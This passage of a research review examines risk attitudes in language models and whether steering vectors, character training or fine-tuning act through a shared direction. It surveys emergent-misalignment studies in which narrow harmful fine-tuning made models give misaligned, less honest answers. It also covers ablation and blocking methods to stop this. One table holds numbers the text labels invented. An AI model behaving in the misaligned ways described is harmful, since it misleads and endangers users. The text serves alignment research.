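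The task itself also makes steering difficult, because a model that multiplies each prize by its probability and chooses the largest result will pick the risky option however cautious its tone is. To change its answer, the vector would have to change which calculation the model performs. Supervised training demonstrates the new calculation directly, which may be why it did better. This is a conjecture, and it does not explain why Llama was easier to steer than Gemma.

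Results on Qwen improved from poor to 39% in the July version, which suggests that details of the set-up, such as the layer or the strength, matter a great deal. The poor results are therefore weak evidence that Qwen lacks a usable direction for caution.

### Uneven transfer across goods

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* gives four newer models the same degree of caution without training them on gambles. The researchers wrote a constitution, a short list of first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". They put it in the prompt of one copy of each model, the teacher, and trained a second copy without it to match the teacher's word probabilities on 960 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a secure job for a higher salary. None of the dilemmas had lettered options or tables of probabilities.

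The study scores models by how often they pick the option that is best for an agent with the utility function above. This is not always the safest option, since the target agent prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5. The table shows this score for Gemma-4-31B, with the shift in log-odds in brackets. For the character-trained model, the researchers compared twelve constitutions and chose the one with the highest average score on the three money tests.

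| Test | Untrained | Character training | Tie training | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own money, medium stakes | 25.0% | 86.0% (+2.9) | 90.0% (+3.3) | 59.0% (+1.5) |
| Own money, high stakes | 14.0% | 89.0% (+3.9) | 89.4% (+3.9) | 49.5% (+1.8) |
| Own money, astronomical stakes | 2.5% | 96.5% (+7.0) | 86.5% (+5.5) | 33.5% (+3.0) |
| GPU-hours | 23.3% | 81.3% (+2.7) | 54.4% (+1.4) | 28.0% (+0.2) |
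| Lives saved | 14.7% | 14.7% (0.0) | 34.7% (+1.1) | 24.7% (+0.6) |
| A user's money | 21.3% | 26.0% (+0.3) | 80.7% (+2.7) | 44.7% (+1.1) |

The results for supervised fine-tuning on the model's own money illustrate the log-odds argument. In log-odds, the effect of training is twice as large at astronomical stakes as at medium stakes. The trained model still scores lower at astronomical stakes (33.5%, compared with 59% at medium stakes) because the untrained model starts much lower there.

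The log-odds argument cannot explain the results for lives under character training. A shift of 2.9 in log-odds, the smallest for the model's own money, would have raised the score for lives from 14.7% to 76%, but that score did not change. The same shift would have brought the score for a user's money to 83%, but it was 26%.

The relative size of the shift in risk attitude for different goods also depends on the training method. Character training shifted risk attitude about ten times as much for GPU-hours as for a user's money, while tie training shifted it half as much for GPU-hours as for money. A single constant vector with a fixed effect on each good cannot produce both ratios.

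Much of this unevenness is intended. One statement in the constitution limits caution to the model's own resources and says that the model should follow a user's risk preferences when handling the user's money. Lives saved are not the model's resources either, so a model that had learned the constitution well could become more cautious with GPU-hours without becoming more cautious about lives or a user's money. The demonstrations contain no such exception, and on Gemma-4-12B, supervised fine-tuning produced fairly even shifts of 2.5 for GPU-hours, 1.8 for lives and 2.2 for a user's money. The best character-trained version of that model had shifts of 2.6, 0.9 and 1.5 for the same three goods.

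A shared direction can explain this only in a weaker form. Training might push activations along one direction, by an amount that depends on who owns the resources. This push would not be a constant vector, and we cannot tell from behaviour alone whether the model has learned it or separate directions for each good.

As a control, the researchers also trained the models on a constitution that describes a taste for risk. This reduced Gemma-4-31B's score on its own money at medium stakes from 25% to 5.5%, as expected, but raised its score on a user's money from 21.3% to 41.3%. The model apparently became bolder with its own money and more careful with the user's. Both scores fell in the other three models, so this training does not generally move the scores in opposite directions.

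### Blanket caution and calculated caution

A constant push towards caution should also make a model turn down good gambles. The researchers tested this with 64 questions in which the favourable gamble is correct for the target agent but too risky for a more cautious one. In four other sets, they changed the format of the original questions by hiding the choice in a longer document, asking for a tool call, replacing numbers with words such as "likely", or asking what share of a budget to put into a gamble.

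The character-trained Gemma-4-31B behaved almost exactly as expected from a strong constant push toward caution. It gave the cautious answer to every question in the first three formats, put nothing into the gamble when dividing a budget, and rejected every favourable gamble. Its budget answers were typically two tokens long, so it did no visible calculation. The untrained model with the constitution in its prompt took all the favourable gambles, so training lost a distinction that the constitution conveys. On the original benchmark, which uses a different prompt, the trained model's caution was less extreme.

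Character training had a different effect on Qwen3.8-27B. The model made the correct choice on 97% to 100% of questions in the first three formats, chose a suitable budget share 86% of the time and still took 98% of the favourable gambles. Its budget answers were typically about 2,450 tokens long. On the original benchmark, however, it averaged only 39% on the three money tests. The benchmark prompt calls for brief thought and only the label of the chosen option, while the constitution calls for writing the calculation out in full. The model may therefore have learned a procedure that works only when it can write at length. The effect of a vector that simply makes safe options more attractive would not depend so much on answer length.

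The supervised models transferred poorly when they no longer had a list of options to choose from. Both Qwen models usually put the whole budget into the gamble and answered in about nine tokens. None of their budget shares matched the target, compared with 9% and 11% before training. A general increase in caution should have lowered how much they gambled, so these models seem to have learned how to answer a particular kind of question. The supervised Gemma models wrote several hundred tokens, and the smaller one chose a suitable share 52% of the time.

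These results also limit what researchers can infer from the near-constant vector in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Their training examples had single-letter answers, whereas the supervised examples here contain a written calculation. A model that learns to reproduce the calculation can become cautious in every domain where it can apply the formula, without any change along a direction for risk attitude.

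### Caution and impatience

Character training for caution also made all four models more impatient. The models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions that offered a smaller reward now or a larger one later. Averaged over the twelve cautious constitutions, the share of impatient answers rose from 7% to 26% in Gemma-4-31B, from 25% to 43% in Gemma-4-12B, from 33% to 72% in Qwen3.8-27B and from 55% to 68% in Qwen3.5-9B.

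This matches Leng and Nguyen's finding that steering towards risk aversion makes models discount the future more. The controls fit less well. The risk-seeking constitution made both Gemma models and the larger Qwen model more patient, as expected if risk attitude and impatience share an axis. But a risk-neutral constitution had a similar effect, even though it barely changed the Gemma models' agreement with risk-averse statements. An unrelated constitution about a mineral museum raised impatience in Qwen3.8-27B to 53%, so about half of that model's increase may come from this kind of training in general.

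The utility function could also produce the link without a shared direction. To the target agent, $1,000 now and $5,000 next year are worth almost the same because both are close to the maximum utility, so even a slight preference for earlier rewards would make it take the $1,000. The cautious constitutions also describe the model as content with enough, while the risk-neutral one describes every additional unit as worth the same as the last, which makes the larger reward more attractive. Questions with small rewards, such as $1 now or $5 later, would help separate these explanations, since the utility function is almost linear at that scale.

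### Whether untrained models have one risk attitude

If models normally use one direction for risk across domains, a model that is cautious in one domain should tend to be cautious in others even without special training. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* tested six models on steering a drone through wind and obstacles, assigning urgency levels to patients, and investing money. Each task had 100 trials and five possible actions, from cautious to aggressive.

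Five of the six models ranked in the same order on all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. The researchers noticed this pattern after seeing the results, and leaving out a model that doesn't fit can make any pattern look stronger. But even if we can choose which of the six models to leave out, three random orderings would agree perfectly on the other five at most once in 2,400 cases (6/120²).

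The models' sensitivity to perceived risk was less consistent, and their ranking on it changed from task to task. A constant vector would most likely change a model's general level of caution but not its sensitivity, so the two measures could well have different sources.

A stable ranking does not show that each model has a single direction for risk, since broad training could have shifted several separate directions together. The evidence also comes from comparing models, while the shared-direction explanation is about what happens inside one model.

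A model's risk attitude may also be consistent across domains because the model applies the same arithmetic everywhere. Mikaelson and colleagues find that newer models are more consistent because they more often calculate expected values and choose the highest. The choices of models such as GPT-5.6 Sol depend surprisingly little on whether a gamble involves money or something else, or even on legal and moral constraints. These models calculate expected values without being trained to do so, while the supervised models learned to calculate a risk-averse utility.

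Claude Opus 5 is more sensitive to the domain and to how researchers ask the question. Its certainty equivalent for the gamble worth 10 units on average changed by 0.95 units when researchers reversed the order of the options, and by 1.46 when they showed all the offers together instead of one at a time. The same changes had no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Presentation can therefore cause part of the difference between two domains, at least for some models. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that choices between lotteries may not predict risky behaviour by agents, such as breaking safety rules.

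Training that contains no gambles can also change how much risk models take. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models in *AI as Decision-Maker* and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse in economic tasks. A 10% increase in a model's ethics score reduced its risk appetite by 2% to 8%. The persona explanation fits this transfer at least as well as a risk-specific direction does, since a more scrupulous character would plausibly also be more careful with money.

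## Testing whether the direction carries the transfer

Suppose a model trained to gamble with money also begins to recommend bolder medical treatments, and adding a risk vector to the original model produces the same recommendations. The vector can cause the change, but training may have caused it in another way. Wang and colleagues found that a vector trained on risky or safe choices works as well as an adapter, so such a vector is sufficient. They did not remove its direction from a fine-tuned model to see whether the learned behaviour would disappear.

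Statisticians call the untested claim mediation: training changes how far activations lie along the direction, and that change causes the new behaviour. To test it, researchers undo the change along the direction and leave everything else that training did in place. If s is the log-odds of the bold recommendation, the mediated share is

(s_trained − s_removed) / (s_trained − s_original)

If the original model recommends the bold treatment 30% of the time, the trained model 60%, and the trained model without the direction 40%, then removing the direction reverses 20 of the 30 percentage points, and the mediated share is two thirds. The remaining third of the change has some other cause.

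### Three ways to remove a direction

The simplest test is to ablate the direction in the fine-tuned model. Ordinary ablation sets the projection to zero, which can leave the model with less of the property than it had before training. For example, if training raises the projection onto a risk direction from 2 to 4, ablation removes all 4 instead of only the 2 that training added. A cleaner test replaces the fine-tuned model's projection with the original model's, as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* did in models trained on false facts.

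The source of v also matters. If v is the average change that training made to the activations, restoring the original projection onto v undoes much of the training, whatever v represents. If the model then becomes less bold, this would show that the change acts through one direction, but not that the direction represents risk or that other domains use it.

Researchers can instead block the direction during training. They replace each activation h with (I − vvᵀ)h while the model learns, then remove the projection and test whether the behaviour has spread. The block may prevent the model from learning the training task, leaving no learned behaviour to spread. The model may also learn to work around the block. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) analyses this in a two-layer linear model, where training can bypass the projection only by restoring the concept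 elsewhere. If a behaviour spreads despite the block, ordinary training may still have relied on the blocked direction.

The most direct test of a shared direction is cross-domain ablation, in which researchers take the vector from a model trained in one domain and ablate it in a model trained in another. The second model's training played no part in producing the vector, so any effect must come from something the two models have in common.

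### Ablation after harmful fine-tuning

Researchers have run all three tests on emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on narrow harmful data. Most of the experiments train models on code with hidden security flaws, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. The researchers then ask the trained model unrelated questions, and another language model judges how many of the answers are coherent but misaligned.

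Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) argued for a shared direction in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They computed a difference-of-means vector for each misaligned model. According to Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, the cosines between vectors from different datasets were mostly above 0.8. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, report that Soligo and colleagues also suppressed misaligned behaviour across models.

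Li and colleagues challenged this result by taking a direction from a less similar dataset, insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) ran a similar test in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. The table shows the share of misaligned answers before and after ablation in models trained on bad medical advice.

| Study and model | Source of the removed direction | Before | After |
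|---|---|---|---|
| Drake and Eberstadt, Qwen2.5-32B | the same model | 21.4% | 9.8% |
| Li and colleagues, Olmo-3.1-32B | the same model | 4.48% | 1.30% |
| Li and colleagues, Olmo-3.1-32B | a model trained on insecure code | 4.48% | 15.28% |

When Drake and Eberstadt removed a random direction instead, the rate stayed near 22%, so the reduction depends on the model's own direction. Removing the model's own direction at every layer lowered the rate to 3.1% but made more answers incoherent. Removing the insecure-code direction did not reduce misalignment.

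In Li and colleagues' experiment, removing the insecure-code direction more than tripled the rate. This may have happened because the medical model's activations normally lie on the harmless side of that direction, so that setting the projection to zero moved them towards harm. Setting the projection to the original model's value instead would test this.

The format of the training data also affects the direction. In Olmo, the medical and financial directions have a cosine of 0.77, while the medical and insecure-code directions have a cosine of −0.04. When Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice as code without changing its content, the new direction in a Qwen model had a cosine of only 0.46 with the original. The direction from a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, had a cosine of 0.80 with the medical direction, probably in part because both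 datasets consist of ordinary conversation.

High cosines can also come from the uneven spread of activations. Drake and Eberstadt's financial and sports directions had a cosine of 0.57, but rescaling the activation space so that activations varied equally along every axis reduced it to 0.04. After rescaling, the closest pair was medical advice and insecure code, at 0.27. Directions from repeated training runs on the same code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84.

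Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, avoided circularity by finding the directions before any harmful training. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B on the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious, and kept the few directions along which the activations differed most. Removing these directions from a model already trained on bad advice reduced misalignment by 36%, while removing random directions did not reduce it. The directions may include something like risk attitude, since they contrast recklessness with caution, but the experiment measured misaligned answers rather than choices between gambles.

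Haseeb and Tahir traced the effect to particular attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention. They trained three Qwen2.5-3B models, one each on medical, financial and sports advice, and found the five heads in each that moved activations most towards its misalignment direction. Three of the five were the same in every model. Restoring the five heads' original outputs lowered misalignment from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. Restoring the outputs of random sets of heads instead gave average rates of 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%, respectively.

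They then copied the outputs of the three shared heads from one model into another. The copied outputs affected the receiving model's preference for misaligned answers 59% to 119% as much as its own outputs did. This is good evidence that the three kinds of advice share a mechanism, although the tests used only nine prompts.

### Blocking the direction during training

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) introduced blocking for this purpose in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. According to Drake and Eberstadt, it reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Nadaf points out that the directions come from comparing the original model with one that is already misaligned, so researchers must first produce the misalignment they want to prevent.

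Drake and Eberstadt blocked a single persona direction while training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. The misalignment rate was 1.6%, compared with 4.75% after ordinary training and 4.4% when they blocked a random direction. The model still learned much of its task: 8.0% of its coherent code had security flaws, versus 10.4% after the random block. The result comes from one training run, but it is what we would expect if the direction carried the transfer, since blocking it prevented most of the spread without preventing most of the learning.

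Nadaf's block had a larger effect but is harder to interpret. It reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions left it at 27.5%. However, it also reduced the rate of the bad advice the model was being trained to give from 90% to zero, so misalignment may have disappeared only because the model never learned the narrow behaviour it would have generalised from. When Nadaf applied the same projection to the weight updates instead of the activations, misalignment stayed at about 27%.

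Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, combined blocking with a cross-domain test. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on incorrect financial advice and found 20 sparse-autoencoder features that could both cause and repair misalignment. They then trained the original model on six other domains, including health, career and legal advice, with a penalty on any movement of these features in the harmful direction. For a feature whose activation z rises with misalignment, the training objective is

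L = L_task + λ · max(0, z_trained − z_original)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. At one strength, misalignment fell by 93% on average, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and performance on the training task fell by 4%. Features found with financial advice therefore lie on the main route by which the other kinds of bad advice spread.

Misalignment returned when training continued for more epochs, even under strong penalties, so it does not depend only on the penalised features. Restoring the original activations at the blocked layer removed the misalignment again, which suggests that the model had started using other directions in that layer. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found some of these directions and kept misalignment lower by penalising both sets of features.

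Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) proposed a different method in *Persona Vectors*. They found a vector for a trait such as evil by comparing activations under opposite system prompts, and added it to the activations during fine-tuning. This can reduce how much of the trait the weights learn. Suppose the training task requires a shift of 2 units along the vector. If researchers add 3 units, the weights need to learn a shift of −1, so the trait should be weak once they stop adding the vector. If they subtract 3 units instead, the weights need to learn a shift of 5, and the trait should be stronger than after ordinary training.

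Drake and Eberstadt found the second effect. They steered Qwen2.5-7B away from the persona while training it on bad medical advice, and misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three training runs. Steering with random vectors gave 15.5% to 19.4%. The increase suggests that this training depends on the direction. When they steered towards the persona during training on insecure code, no broad misalignment appeared. They conclude that misalignment is more than movement along a line, but the same result follows from the arithmetic, since the added vector leaves the weights less to learn.

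Steering during training can also change behaviour that researchers did not target. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) added a hallucination vector while training three models on data that teaches them to make things up. At the highest strength, the hallucination score was still at least 70% in every model. But the success rate of harmful requests fell from 61% to 22% in a Llama model and from 72% to 4% in a Qwen model of similar size. Accuracy on a general knowledge test changed by at most 2.1 percentage points across the strengths, so the test would not have revealed this side effect.

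### How risky financial advice differs from gambling

Risky financial advice is the closest of these datasets to a gamble, but it mixes risk with harm. Preferring a gamble to a sure sum of the same expected value is not a mistake, whereas the advice data contain answers that would hurt the person asking. Advice to put all one's savings into a single small company increases both variance and likely harm, so a model trained on it could learn to favour either.

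Questions where the cautious option is the harmful one would help show whether a model has become risk-seeking or has learned to give harmful advice. If a 25-year-old asks whether to keep a pension entirely in cash, a risk-seeking model should recommend shares, while a model that has learned to give harmful advice should recommend cash.

The medical and financial directions in Olmo are similar, and existing results suggest that both reflect harmful or bad advice in general rather than an appetite for risk. One example of bad medical advice that Li and colleagues quote tells a would-be blood donor to avoid new exercise and supplements for at least six months, which is wrong but overcautious rather than reckless.

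Training on risky financial data also made Llama-3.3-70B less honest. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), this training lowered the model's score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2% and raised the misaligned share of its answers from zero to 40.7%. A preference for variance would not by itself cause this drop in honesty.

A single misalignment score also cannot show whether a model takes more risks. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight models and found that similar overall rates can come from very different mixes of these behaviours.

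### A cross-domain experiment on gambles

Researchers could apply these tests to risk attitude by training separate copies of one model on gambles over money, health and careers. In each domain, one copy would learn to choose the riskier option and another the safer one. Subtracting the risk-averse copy's mean activations from the risk-seeking copy's would give a vector for that domain. Both copies would train on the same questions, so the subtraction should remove most of what they learned about the subject and the format.

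The two options in each question should have the same expected value and the same possible outcomes, so that a model cannot succeed by calculating averages or picking the largest number. In a money question, both options might pay $0, $50 or $100. The first has probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%, and the second has probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%. Both pay $50 on average, but the second has twice the standard deviation. The same numbers could be days without symptoms in a health question or paid performances in a question about a musician's career.

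The test questions should also include risky options with a slightly lower expected value than the safe ones, because even a very weak preference can decide the choice when the expected values are equal. Mikaelson and colleagues first test models on gambles with bare numbers and then measure how much a realistic setting changes the answers. Using bare-number gambles as a baseline here would also show whether a domain's results differ because of its subject or because of its payoffs.

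Several details of training could mislead the researchers:

- Each domain should have its own layout, such as lettered options, full sentences or tool calls. Otherwise the vectors could match because of the format.
- Replies should be equally long in every domain. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that the apparently rapid repair of misaligned models largely disappeared once they controlled for response length.
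- Researchers should measure transfer at several points in training. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and it appeared after the models had nearly mastered the training task.
- The experiment should include both adapters and full fine-tuning. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments on insecure code, misalignment fell from 10.4% with rank-1 adapters to 1.3% with rank-64 adapters, and was close to zero after full fine-tuning.

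The main test would be to take the bold health model and, while it answers questions about careers, restore its original projection along the vector from the money models. The vector, the training and the test questions would then each come from a different domain. The three domains can be assigned to these roles in six ways, and a shared direction should work in all six.

Researchers could then train a new health model with the money direction blocked and compare it with an unblocked model that gambles equally often on health questions. If the two models didn't match in this way, weaker transfer in the blocked model might only mean that it had learned less.

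The random vectors used for comparison should account for about as much of the variation in activations as the money vector does, because removing a direction that the model hardly uses would have little effect anyway. Nadaf did not run this stricter control.

The experiment also needs a general persona vector, which could come from Nadaf's prompts about reckless and cautious speakers. The researchers should test the ablated model's comprehension of the gambles by asking it which option is riskier and how likely the worst outcome is.

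### Invented results for and against a shared direction

All the numbers in this table are invented. Except in the last row, they show how often a model trained to gamble with health chooses the riskier option in career questions.

| Condition | Supports a shared direction | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30% | 30% |
| After training on health gambles | 60% | 60% |
| Health vector removed | 33% | 33% |
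| Money vector removed | 36% | 58% |
| Random vectors removed, average | 59% | 59% |
| General persona vector removed | 56% | 57% |
| Riskier option correctly identified, money vector removed | 96% | 96% |

In the first set of results, the money vector mediates 78% of the transfer from health to careers, measured in log-odds, and the model still understands the questions. In the second, it mediates only 7%. Removing the health vector eliminates most of the transfer in both sets, so the 7% figure would mean that money and health training act through different directions, not that ablation is too weak a method.

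If removing the money vector lowered the rate to 48%, the mediated share would be 39%, an intermediate result that would fit a partly shared direction. If removing the persona vector lowered the rate as much as removing the money vector did, the transfer might come from a generally reckless character. The researchers could then subtract the persona component from the money vector and repeat the test with what remains.

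### Parts of the design that risk studies have carried out

None of the following experiments takes a vector learned from one kind of gamble and removes it from a model trained on another kind. Wang and colleagues trained models and extracted vectors, but their questions mix many subjects, so the experiment does not provide separate vectors for money, health and careers. Lee and colleagues changed how much models bet by adding a direction built from the models' own betting, but these models had not been trained on gambles. Bozoukov and colleagues removed the part of their risk vectors that was shared with insecure-code vectors, but did not do the same with vectors from another kind of gamble. Studies of learned risk aversion have measured how far caution about money spreads to computing time and lives saved.
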